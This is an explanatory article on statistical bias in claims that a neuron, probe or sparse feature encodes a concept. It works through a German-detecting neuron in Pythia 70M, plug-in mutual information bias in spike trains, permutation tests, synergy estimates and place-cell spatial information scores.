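# Statistical bias in claims that a unit or feature encodes a concept

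## What it means to say that a unit encodes a concept

Neuroscientists and AI researchers often report that one small part of a brain, or of an artificial neural network, "encodes" a concept. A cell in a rat's brain may encode a place, and an artificial neuron may encode whether a review is positive. The evidence is usually a score for how closely that part's activity is related to the concept. Statistical bias can make this score too high, sometimes high enough to suggest a relation where there is none. The size of the error depends on how the researchers computed the score and what they compared it with.

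For example, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, identified neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M as a detector of German. Pythia 70M is a small language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and it has 12,288 neurons (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). Quirke and colleagues recorded every neuron's activity 10,000 times on German text and 10,000 times on English text, all from the European Parliament. For each neuron, they fitted a cut-off between "German" and "English" on 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000. Neuron 669 did best, with an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines the share of "German" guesses that are right with the share of German inputs that the cut-off identifies, and a perfect score is 1.

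Whether neuron 669 encodes German depends on what "encode" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

### Kinds of unit

A unit is anything, whether or not it is a neuron, that has one activity value for each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines it about as broadly, as any scalar function of a network's inputs. For a brain cell, the value might be the number of electrical spikes in a short period. For an artificial neuron, it is the output after the neuron sums its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum.

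Two other kinds of unit are combinations of neurons. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. Its learned weights define a probe direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A sparse feature is a dictionary entry together with its activity on each input.

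The scores work the same way for all of these, which is why a bias that neuroscientists found in brain cells can also appear in language models. But the number of candidates varies widely, and a search through more of them is more likely to find one that fits by chance. Pythia 70M has 12,288 neurons and the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 524,288, while both have infinitely many possible directions.

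A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name and label. Even a seemingly simple concept like "German" has unclear boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues found a French neuron that was also active on French names in non-French text. They consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one concept.

### Four claims that share a word

The weakest reading of "neuron 669 encodes German" is that the neuron's activity is statistically dependent on whether the input is German. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a conception of representation that requires only this kind of dependence, so that a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

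It is easy to misidentify the concept that a unit's activity tracks, because concepts often occur together. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) imagine a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples, using only a variety that turns red as it ripens. Activity that tracks color will pass the test. Its relation to ripeness disappears if the experimenters switch to a variety that can be green when ripe and compare apples of the same color. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar worry about their parliamentary texts, which resemble each other in style and topic, so a probe for a language might detect one of those instead.

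A stronger reading is that a simple rule can identify the concept from the activity on new inputs. Signals from the retina carry information about which object is in view, but Baker and colleagues point out that a linear decoder cannot extract it without further processing. For a single unit, how well such a rule works depends mostly on how much the unit's activity overlaps between inputs with and without the concept. A neuron could be slightly but reliably more active on German than on English and still be useless for telling whether the next sentence is German.

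Neither reading implies that training put the concept there. A network with random weights still passes its input along in scrambled form, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a probe that read the sentiment of film reviews from such a network with better than trivial accuracy. For neuron 669, evidence from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, suggests that training did produce the detector. Quirke and colleagues found that the neuron became a good detector mostly around checkpoint 10, and its F1 reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13.

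The strongest of the four claims is that the network uses the information. Quirke and colleagues tested this by ablation, which means removing a unit's contribution and measuring how the output changes. They fixed the neuron's activity at its average on English text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting German. This raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.4 percent at checkpoint 20 but by over 10 percent at checkpoint 100. So for a stretch of training the neuron detected German very well but hardly affected the model's predictions. During training 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85, and ablating most of them never had a noticeable effect on either language.

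Activations may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction between decodable information and information the model uses, in small models of nested brackets. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this mismatch and its reverse in image models that count objects. The study replaced the activity at one position with activity from another input. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from positions showing objects, but replacing that activity no longer changed the answer. In middle layers, the replacement flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

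Philosophers disagree about what the word "represents" should require. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) requires that a unit activate along with the concept and play a functional role that is disrupted when the unit is removed. By that standard, he finds the evidence for concepts in single units very weak. Harding adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong, a condition that *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects. This condition matters when a neuron that responds to French text is active on a French name in an English sentence. The neuron may be misrepresenting the sentence as French, or it may never have stood for "French text". Baker and colleagues decline to rank the conceptions because these serve different research purposes.

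A claim that a unit encodes a concept needs evidence for that specific claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes ordinary estimation error from a mismatch between what a researcher measured and what they claim. Better statistics can reduce estimation error, but they can't turn a measure of association between a unit and a concept into evidence that the model uses the unit for that concept.

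Ablation can also mislead, because if several neurons do the same job, removing one may change nothing, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They instead trained image classifiers with a penalty on selectivity, which is how much more a unit responds to one class than to others. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for sets of units whose removal would harm one task and spare another. In one type of recurrent network, ablating selective units did not separate the tasks, scoring 0.00 on their index, but ablating suitable combinations of units did, with scores of up to 0.47.

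### The scores

Most scores in this field can be calculated from a small table of counts. For example, a simplified neuron that is either active or inactive might be active on 45 of 50 German texts and 5 of 50 English texts.

Mutual information is how many bits of uncertainty about a concept are removed by knowing a unit's activity. Entropy measures this uncertainty as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible answers. German and English are equally likely before the neuron is observed, so the entropy is 1 bit. The probability of German is 45/50 if the neuron is active and 5/50 if it is inactive, and in both cases the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

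| Score | Formula | In the example | With no relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | H(concept) − H(concept given activity) | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Selectivity index | (best − rest) / (best + rest) | (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 | 0 |
| AUROC | chance of higher activity with the concept, plus half the chance of a tie | 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Probe accuracy | right guesses / all guesses | 90 / 100 = 0.90 | 0.5 for two equal classes |

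In the selectivity index, "best" is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most, and "rest" is its average over the other classes. Leavitt and Morcos note that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low index, so a unit with a low index can still be informative. AUROC is the chance that a unit is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. Values near 0 are as informative as values near 1, because they mean that the unit is reliably less active when the concept is present. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists examples of both for a language task. A neuron whose description is about French connectors has an AUROC of 1.000, and one whose description is about French words of possession has an AUROC of 0.017.

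Rare concepts make some of these numbers misleading. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 tokens are German, and the neuron is active on 9 of them and on 999 of the other 9,990. AUROC and accuracy are both still 0.90. Yet fewer than 1 in 100 of the tokens that activate the neuron are German, and a rule that always guesses "not German" would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked for this weakness by deleting half of a concept's labels at random, which should lower the score of a unit that responds to the whole concept. Accuracy fell by more than a thousandth for only 24 percent of units on average, compared with 53 percent for AUROC, computed with the concept as the label, and 94 percent for F1. F1 can also mislead if the test data are unrepresentative. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for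 less than half of its activity and section headings accounted for the rest.

### Three sources of inflation

Sampling bias is the average error in an estimate that comes from having finitely many samples. Suppose a neuron unrelated to language happens to be active on six of ten German texts and four of ten English texts. The plug-in estimate of mutual information, which treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, is then 0.03 bits, although the true value is 0. If the neuron were instead active on four German texts and six English texts, the estimate would also be 0.03 bits, so the errors do not cancel and the estimate is too high on average. A formula from work on spike trains approximates the size of this bias.

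Picking the best of many candidates creates a separate problem. If all 12,288 neurons in Pythia 70M were active or inactive at random, two or three would still match the language of at least 18 of those 20 texts. A researcher who picked the best one and reported its score on the same texts would announce a German neuron with 90 percent accuracy. This practice is called double dipping. Quirke and colleagues had far more data. With 4,000 independent test values, the best of 12,288 random neurons would reach an accuracy of only about 53 percent, so this kind of luck cannot explain neuron 669.

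The remaining source is the wrong baseline. Words like "und" and "der" identify German by themselves, so a rule that looked only at the current token might also do well. It would be fairer to compare an F1 of 0.97 with the score of such a rule, or of the best neuron in an untrained network, than with a coin toss. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) goes further by measuring what a network's activations add to the information already in a baseline such as word identity.

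More data reduces sampling bias, and fresh data removes selection bias. Neither corrects a wrong baseline, which exaggerates how well the unit encodes the concept by the same amount at any sample size.

### The permutation test

To find out how high a score can get by chance, researchers often build a null distribution, which is the set of scores the same analysis gives when the relation is absent by construction. A permutation test does this by shuffling the data, and for the German neuron it would work as follows.

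1. Compute the score on the real data.
2. Shuffle the labels "German" and "English" among the texts, leaving the neuron's activity as it was.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the computation B times, to get B null scores.
5. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the real one, and compute p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

With 999 shuffles and 4 null scores at or above the real one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The added 1 counts the real labeling, which is one of the arrangements that chance could have produced. *How do my distributions differ?* explains that adding it keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, and *Exact testing with random permutations* proves the formula under stated conditions. Some descriptions, such as the one in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, divide the count of null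 scores at or above the real one by the number of shuffles, without adding 1 to either.

The formula also limits how small p can be. If no null score reaches the real one, p is 1/(B + 1), so 100 shuffles can never give a value below 1/101, or about 0.0099. That is low enough for a single test at the usual 0.05 threshold, for which even 20 shuffles are enough, but far too high for 12,288 separate tests. A researcher who divides 0.05 by the number of neurons, a standard correction, needs at least 245,759 shuffles before any neuron can pass. Alternatively, the researcher can score every neuron in each shuffle and keep only the highest score. The p-value then applies to the best neuron, and the null distribution already accounts for the advantage of having picked it.

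Shuffling is valid only if the shuffled arrangements would be as likely as the real one when there is no relation. Tokens from one text share a language and a topic, so shuffling them one by one overstates the number of independent observations. Shuffling whole texts avoids this. A low p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that the shuffle simulates, which here is that activity and language are unrelated. The test therefore supports the weakest of the four claims and provides no evidence about training or use.

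### Significance and size

A low p-value does not mean a strong relation either, which is easy to forget with language models because text is so plentiful. In a sample of ten million tokens, half German and half English, a neuron might be active on 50.1 percent of the German tokens and 49.9 percent of the English ones. If the tokens were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion tries. But the AUROC is only 0.501 and the mutual information is about 0.000003 bits. The neuron barely distinguishes German from English, yet it would count as a discovery if judged by its p-value alone.

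With enough data, almost any neuron will pass the significance test, because few things in a language model are exactly unrelated to the language of the text. The difference between the neuron's score and the average score under the null is a better measure of effect size, because it does not keep growing with the number of tokens.

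## Information carried by spike trains

Neuroscientists encountered the upward bias of plug-in mutual information when they tried to measure how much a brain cell's spikes reveal about a stimulus. In a typical experiment, they present each of several stimuli repeatedly and record the cell's response on every trial, either as a count of spikes or as a pattern of which short time bins contain a spike. Recordings from living mammals are short, so there are few trials for each stimulus. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, note that the resulting error is sometimes as large as the information itself.

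Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, which *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) defines for neural recordings. The response entropy, H(R), measures how much the cell's response varies over all trials. The noise entropy, H(R|S), measures how much it varies between repeats of the same stimulus. The information is H(R) − H(R|S), which is zero if responses to repeats of one stimulus vary as much as responses to all the stimuli together.

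### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Suppose a cell gives eight different responses equally often, whatever the stimulus. Its true entropy is 3 bits. Ten trials cannot be divided evenly among eight responses, and chance usually makes the observed frequencies even more uneven. Uneven frequencies have lower entropy, so the plug-in estimate from ten trials averages only 2.395 bits. With 100 trials, the average is 2.949 bits.

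This matters because the two entropies rest on different amounts of data. In an experiment with ten stimuli and ten trials per stimulus, the response entropy comes from all 100 trials, but the noise entropy for each stimulus comes from only ten. For a cell that carries no information, the estimated information therefore averages 2.949 − 2.395 = 0.554 bits. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) explain in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* that chance differences between the responses to different stimuli make the stimuli look easier to tell apart than they are.

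*Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) uses an expansion that yields a formula for the approximate size of the error. Let pᵢ be the true probability of response i, and fᵢ its observed frequency in n trials.

1. The plug-in entropy −Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ equals the true entropy, plus Σ (pᵢ − fᵢ) ln pᵢ, minus Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/pᵢ). Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.
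2. The middle term averages to zero, because fᵢ equals pᵢ on average. The last term is never negative, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average.
3. When the frequencies are close to the probabilities, the last term is about Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ)²/(2pᵢ). The average of (fᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The last term therefore averages Σ (1 − pᵢ)/(2n), which is (R − 1)/(2n) for R possible responses.
4. The response entropy uses all N trials, so it is too low by (R − 1)/(2N). For a stimulus with Nₛ trials, the entropy is too low by (R − 1)/(2Nₛ). That stimulus has a weight of Nₛ/N in the noise entropy, so it contributes (R − 1)/(2N), and S stimuli contribute S(R − 1)/(2N).
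5. Subtracting the noise entropy from the response entropy leaves an upward error in the information:

bias ≈ (S − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Miller published this leading term in 1955, in a note for psychologists. In *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples* (1995), Treves and Panzeri rederived it for neural recordings as the first term of a series in powers of 1/N and found that it agreed with simulations. The formula also applies to artificial neurons once their activity has been sorted into bins.

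For ten stimuli, eight responses and 100 trials, the formula gives 9 × 7/(2 × 100 × 0.693), or about 0.45 bits. This is about a fifth below the exact value of 0.554 bits, because ten trials per stimulus are too few for the approximation in step 3. With 1,000 trials, the formula gives about 0.045 bits, which differs from the exact value by less than 0.001 bits.

The formula also follows from a standard test of independence. Multiplying the plug-in information in bits by 2N ln 2 gives the likelihood-ratio statistic for a table with S rows and R columns. If stimulus and response are independent and the table is well filled, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (S − 1)(R − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the bias is approximately (S − 1)(R − 1)/(2N ln 2).

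The chi-square distribution also gives the spread of the estimates. In the example with 1,000 trials, the estimate for a cell that carries no information averages 0.045 bits with a standard deviation of 0.008, and it must exceed about 0.06 bits to be significant at the 0.05 level. Averaging over more cells does not remove the bias. The average over 200 such cells would be 0.045 bits with a standard error of 0.0006, which looks like very strong evidence that the cells carry a small amount of information.

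The bias also distorts comparisons between codes. Ince and colleagues warn that it can make spike timing seem important when it isn't. With four time bins, a cell has 16 possible spike patterns but only five possible spike counts. For ten stimuli and 1,000 trials, the formula gives a bias of 0.097 bits for the patterns and 0.026 bits for the counts. The patterns would therefore appear to carry 0.07 bits more than the counts even if spike timing carried no information.

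### Subtracting the expected error

The simplest correction subtracts the bias that the formula predicts. The difficulty is in choosing R, since some stimuli may never evoke some responses. If stimulus s can evoke Rₛ of the responses, Panzeri and Treves show that the leading bias becomes

bias ≈ [Σ Rₛ − R − (S − 1)] / (2N ln 2) bits

This reduces to the earlier formula when every Rₛ equals R. It can also be negative, and Paninski corrects the common belief that plug-in information is always biased upward. Suppose each of ten stimuli always evokes its own response, and the experimenter draws the stimuli at random. The information then equals the entropy of the stimuli, and the plug-in estimate is too low by 9/(2N ln 2) bits. Such reliable cells are rare, so in practice the bias is nearly always upward.

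The Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2N) nats to each plug-in entropy, where m is the number of different responses observed. With few trials, some possible responses have not occurred yet, so m is too low and the correction is too small. Using all R responses for every stimulus makes the correction too large.

Panzeri and Treves estimate the number of possible responses separately for each stimulus, as follows.

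1. Pick a candidate for Rₛ, somewhere between the number of responses observed and R.
2. Estimate the probability of each response by Bayes's rule. The prior is equal for all the responses observed, and lower for the ones not observed, by an amount that depends on the number of trials per observed response.
3. Use these probabilities to compute how many different responses Nₛ trials should produce on average, which is Σ [1 − (1 − Pᵢ)^Nₛ].
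4. Repeat for the other candidates, and keep the one whose expected number is closest to the number observed.

They admit the prior is crude. But it affects only the correction term, so a poor guess causes much less error than it would in a Bayesian estimate of the information itself.

They tested the method on simulated cells with 16 stimuli, 16 response bins and many combinations of stimulus and response that almost never occurred. Without correction, the bias fell to a few percent of the true information only at about 256 trials per stimulus. Their correction reached the same accuracy at about 16 trials per stimulus, or one per response bin. Corrections that counted only the observed responses, or all 16 bins, did little better than no correction. They recommend using about as many response bins as trials per stimulus, and at least as many trials per stimulus as stimuli.

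### Extrapolation and Bayesian estimates

Another approach is to measure how the estimate changes with the amount of data and extrapolate to infinitely many trials. Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, did this for H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. An immobilized fly watched a pattern of vertical stripes moving at random. They divided the spike train into 3-millisecond bins and treated each 30-millisecond window as a ten-letter word, in which each letter showed whether there was a spike. They computed the plug-in entropy from all of the data and from smaller fractions of it, and fitted the curve

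estimate = H₀ + a/N + b/N²

where H₀ is the entropy for unlimited data. For 30-millisecond windows the correction was only about one part in a thousand. They treated the noise entropy, which came from repeats of the same movement, in the same way. The total entropy was 157 bits per second, and the difference between the two entropies was 78 bits per second, or about 1.8 bits per spike.

Longer windows need far more data. Strong and colleagues estimated that a 100-millisecond window has roughly 200,000 words of non-negligible probability, so sampling each many times would take much more than three hours of recording. To find where the extrapolation fails, they computed a lower bound on the entropy from how often two randomly chosen words are identical. This bound is less sensitive to the amount of data. The true entropy cannot be below the bound, but the plug-in estimate fell below it at around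 100 milliseconds, so they did not rely on estimates from longer windows.

In the version that Ince and colleagues describe for mutual information, researchers compute the score on all of the trials, on each half and on each quarter. That takes seven computations. Fitting the curve through the three averages gives

corrected score = (8 × full − 6 × half + quarter) / 3

For the cell that carries no information, the formula gives 0.045 bits with 1,000 trials, 0.091 with 500 and 0.182 with 250, so the corrected score is zero. But the large multipliers magnify random error. According to Ince and colleagues, every bias correction adds variance, so the uncorrected score is better for testing whether a cell carries any information. A permutation test needs no correction because, if the cell carries no information, the same bias inflates the real and shuffled scores. Researchers do need a correction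 to report a number of bits or compare two codes.

The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator does not require every response to occur many times. It is Bayesian, so it needs a prior over the possible response distributions, and a prior that looks neutral can largely determine the entropy estimate before any data are seen. For example, if there are many possible responses and the prior treats all distributions as equally likely, nearly all of those distributions have almost the same entropy. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek therefore average over a family of priors, weighted so that all entropy values are about equally likely a priori. Ince and colleagues report that this often improves accuracy considerably, although it is harder to implement than the other corrections.

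### Shuffling

In 1991, Optican and colleagues proposed estimating the bias by shuffling, as in a permutation test, and subtracting a fraction of the shuffled score from the real one. If the cell carries no information, the average shuffled score is a good estimate of the bias.

If the cell carries a lot of information, the shuffled score overestimates the bias. Suppose each of ten stimuli evokes only two of eight possible responses, with equal probability, and all eight responses occur about equally often overall. The true information is then about 1.97 bits. The numbers Rₛ add up to 20, so for 100 trials the bias formula gives (20 − 8 − 9)/(2 × 100 × 0.693), or 0.02 bits. Shuffling allows every response to occur with every stimulus, which raises the numerator from 3 to 63 and the bias to 0.45 bits. Subtracting the shuffled score from the real score leaves about 1.54 bits, more than a fifth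 below the true value.

Panzeri and Treves found the same problem in their simulation, where shuffle subtraction needed about 100 trials per stimulus to match the accuracy of their own method with 16. Shuffle subtraction can also err in the other direction. Some researchers smooth the responses before computing the information, by an amount that depends on how much the responses to each stimulus vary. Shuffling increases this variation, so the shuffled data are smoothed more than the real data, and the shuffled score can be smaller than the bias.

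A later method, the shuffled information estimator, uses shuffling to correct the noise entropy instead. It applies when a response has several parts, such as the activity of several cells or the spikes in several time bins. Within the trials of one stimulus, researchers shuffle each part separately. This preserves how often each cell fires for that stimulus but destroys any coordination between cells. The estimate is

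I_sh = H(R) − H_ind(R|S) + H_sh(R|S) − H(R|S)

H_sh is the noise entropy of the shuffled responses, and H_ind is the noise entropy computed by multiplying the probabilities for the separate parts. With unlimited data these two are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary information. With limited data, H_ind has little bias because the probabilities for single cells are easy to estimate. H_sh has about the same downward bias as H(R|S), since both come from the same number of trials over a similar range of patterns, and these two errors mostly cancel. Ince and colleagues say the method works well when the parts are only weakly correlated, as simultaneously recorded neurons often are.

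### How many trials are enough

Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, compared five procedures: the Panzeri–Treves correction, quadratic extrapolation, the Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator, the shuffled information estimator, and Paninski's Best Universal Bound method, which is designed to keep the largest possible error small whatever the true distribution. They recommend combining the shuffled information estimator with any one of the other four. This gave unbiased estimates with acceptable variance even when the number of trials per stimulus only equaled the number of possible responses.

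In their review, Ince and colleagues illustrate how much data this saves by simulating eight neurons responding to 13 different whisker vibrations, with firing probabilities taken from the part of a rat's cortex that responds to touch. Eight neurons that each either fire or stay silent have 2⁸ = 256 possible joint responses. The bias of the plug-in estimate became negligible at about 8,192 trials per stimulus, or 32 per possible response. The shuffled estimator with the Panzeri–Treves correction was accurate at about 256 trials per stimulus, which is still 3,328 trials across the 13 stimuli. The simulated neurons fired independently of one another, which suits the shuffled estimator particularly well.

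Bias corrections quickly stop working when there is less than about one trial per possible response. For example, a cell with 1,000 equally likely responses has a true entropy of 9.97 bits. Ten trials will almost always give ten different responses, which makes the plug-in entropy 3.32 bits. The Miller–Madow correction gives 3.97 bits. The jackknife, which recomputes the entropy with each trial left out in turn and extrapolates from the change, gives 4.69 bits. Paninski showed that in the extreme case Miller–Madow can recover only half a nat (0.72 bits) and the jackknife only one nat (1.44 bits), however large the bias is.

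He also proved that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Researchers with more trials often use finer time bins, which increases the number of possible responses. If that number grows in proportion to the number of trials, the plug-in, Miller–Madow and jackknife estimates of entropy all converge to wrong values for a wide range of distributions. Their variance still shrinks towards zero, so standard error bars would be narrow and exclude the true value.

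No estimator is guaranteed to converge on the true entropy if the number of trials grows no faster than m^(1−α), where m is the number of possible responses and α is some constant above zero. The same holds for mutual information. To do better with so few trials, researchers have to make assumptions about the distribution of responses.

Recordings of large populations are well beyond this limit. A hundred neurons that are each active or silent have 2¹⁰⁰ joint patterns, so in practice every trial produces a new one. Each pattern then occurs with only one stimulus and seems to identify it perfectly. *Limitations to estimating mutual information in large neural populations* (2020) points out that the plug-in estimate of information will then equal the entropy of the stimuli, whatever the true relation between stimuli and responses. With 32 equally likely stimuli, the estimate would be 5 bits,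 the maximum, even for neurons whose activity is unrelated to the stimuli.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, deal with this by assuming that neurons fire independently of one another for a given stimulus, so they need only one firing probability for each neuron and stimulus. The bias then grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than the number of patterns, and extrapolation in 1/N removes most of it. In a recording of 8,991 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex, 613 neurons were enough to bring the information to within 1 percent of the 5-bit maximum. The reliability of such figures depends on how well the independence assumption holds. It predicted the correlations between neurons well when the mouse saw striped patterns, less well for natural images, and poorly in a recording from a salamander's retina.

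### Synergy between neurons

Limited data can bias estimates of what even two neurons encode together. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two neurons carry about a stimulus into three kinds: redundant information, which both carry; unique information, which only one carries; and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found that limited data inflate estimates of synergy much more than estimates of redundancy.

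Synergy estimates are more biased than redundancy estimates because they require the joint distribution of the pair's responses. If each neuron has R activity levels, the pair has R² joint responses, so the bias in synergy grows roughly as S × R²/N. Redundancy depends only on how each neuron relates to the stimulus, so its bias grows roughly as S × R/N. With too few trials, synergy can appear to exceed redundancy when the reverse is true.

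Lorenz and colleagues tested quadratic extrapolation and shuffle subtraction on simulated pairs of neurons. Both worked well when the number of trials was more than 4 × S × R². Above that number, extrapolation usually overestimated synergy slightly, because the terms it omits from the series are positive. Shuffle subtraction usually underestimated synergy slightly, because shuffled data carry no information and so have a larger bias than the real data. The two corrected values can therefore serve as approximate upper and lower bounds, but these bounds are not guaranteed because they rest on tendencies in simulations.

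A third correction combines the two biases in a weighted sum, with weights chosen to minimize the error on simulated data. It was the most accurate and often worked with fewer trials than the rule requires. With 512 trials and as many stimuli as activity levels, it was accurate for up to six levels, compared with two for the uncorrected estimate.

They then applied the corrections to recordings from three earlier experiments, all of which had more trials than the rule requires. The last column of the table shows how much too high the uncorrected synergy was, as a percentage of the corrected value.

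| Recording | Stimuli (S) | Levels per neuron (R) | Average trials | 4 × S × R² | Excess synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse auditory cortex, loud or soft tone | 2 | 3 | 140 | 72 | about 60% |
| Mouse hippocampus, position on a track | 12 | 2 | 870 | 192 | about 200% |
| Macaque auditory cortex, natural sounds | 399 | 2 | 43,092 | 6,384 | about 800% |

The macaque recording had almost seven times as many trials as the rule requires, yet its uncorrected synergy was about nine times the corrected value. The true synergy was so small that even a modest bias was much larger. The rule indicates when the corrections are reliable, so experimenters who satisfy it still need to apply them. In both auditory recordings, synergy would have wrongly appeared larger than redundancy without correction. Some of the synergy is probably real, because it remained above zero in all three recordings after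 shuffle subtraction, which tends to underestimate it.

Lorenz and colleagues also used recordings of magnetic signals from the brains of 30 people to measure how much information three visual areas carried about a stimulus before it appeared. The answer should be zero, but the uncorrected estimates of information and synergy were both positive until the corrections removed them. After the stimulus appeared, the uncorrected estimate of synergy was again positive. The correction removed almost 17 times as much synergy as it left, and the remainder was not significantly different from zero.

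## Place cells and the choice of shuffle

Place cells are brain cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in one particular spot, called its place field. To identify place cells, neuroscientists usually score each cell by how much information its spikes carry about the animal's position, then compare that score with scores from shuffled data. A cell with few spikes can score high by chance, and the wrong kind of shuffle can make a chance score look significant.

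### Spatial information

The usual score is spatial information, which Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues (1992), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, derived as a simple measure of what a cell's firing rate conveys. Researchers divide the environment into small bins and compute

SI = Σ Pᵢ (rᵢ / r̄) log₂(rᵢ / r̄) bits per spike

where Pᵢ is the share of time the animal spends in bin i, rᵢ is the cell's firing rate there and r̄ is its average rate. Since Pᵢrᵢ/r̄ is the share of the cell's spikes that occur in bin i, the formula compares where the spikes occur with where the animal spends its time. If the two match, the score is zero. If the animal spends equal time in ten bins and the cell fires in only one of them, the score is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits per spike.

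But a cell that fires only once also scores 3.32 bits, wherever the animal happens to be. For a cell that fires at random times, unrelated to position, the average score with ten equal bins depends on the number of spikes:

| Spikes in the recording | Average score by chance (bits per spike) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.03 |

With many spikes, the average is close to (B − 1)/(2n ln 2) for B bins and n spikes, by the same reasoning as for the bias of plug-in information. According to *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, researchers often require a place cell to score at least 0.25 to 0.5 bits per spike, usually along with other criteria. A cell with 20 random spikes would on average score above the lower threshold.

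### Corrections for sparse activity

The problem is worse in calcium imaging, which detects activity from a fluorescent signal and is less sensitive to single spikes than an electrode. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, imaged the hippocampus of nine mice running back and forth on tracks in 20-minute sessions. The average place cell was active in only about 27 of the 50-millisecond time bins in each session. One cell with significant place tuning scored lower than a less active cell without it.

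Subtracting the average score of shuffled data corrects too much for cells that really are tuned to position, as it does for mutual information. Sheintuch and colleagues therefore subtract only a fraction of it, which they estimate for each cell. They assume that the real score's bias is a fixed fraction k of the shuffled score, whatever the length of the recording. Comparing a shorter part of the session with the whole session then gives

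k = (real score, part − real score, whole) / (shuffled score, part − shuffled score, whole)

corrected score = real score, whole − k × shuffled score, whole

Suppose a cell scores 1.6 bits on ten minutes of data and 1.4 on twenty, while its shuffled scores are 0.8 and 0.4. Then k is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and the corrected score is 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 bits. Subtracting the full shuffled score would give 1.0.

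Their other method extrapolates the score to unlimited data. The standard curve, a + b/t + c/t², goes to infinity as the recording time t approaches zero, but the real score cannot. They replaced it with a + b/(1 + ct), which stays finite.

They tested the methods on simulated cells, whose true spatial information they knew. They also tested them on 20-minute samples of real recordings, where they approximated the true value with the score from two hours of data on the same cells. The table shows the average error in bits per spike.

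| Correction | Simulated cells | Real cells |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle subtraction | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Scaled shuffle subtraction | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Standard extrapolation | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| Bounded extrapolation | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Without correction, the simulated cells scored 0.26 bits too high on average. The two new methods removed most of this bias, but the errors for individual cells still had a standard deviation of 0.27 bits. The corrected average over many cells is therefore much more reliable than the corrected score of any one cell.

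Without the correction, spatial information per spike in the hippocampus appeared unrelated to a cell's peak firing rate. With either new method, the information clearly increased with peak rate, because the quieter cells no longer had the larger bias.

### Random shuffles and circular shifts

The simplest way to make a null distribution for a cell is to scatter its spikes at random over the recording. This destroys the spikes' relation to position, but also the rhythm of the cell's activity.

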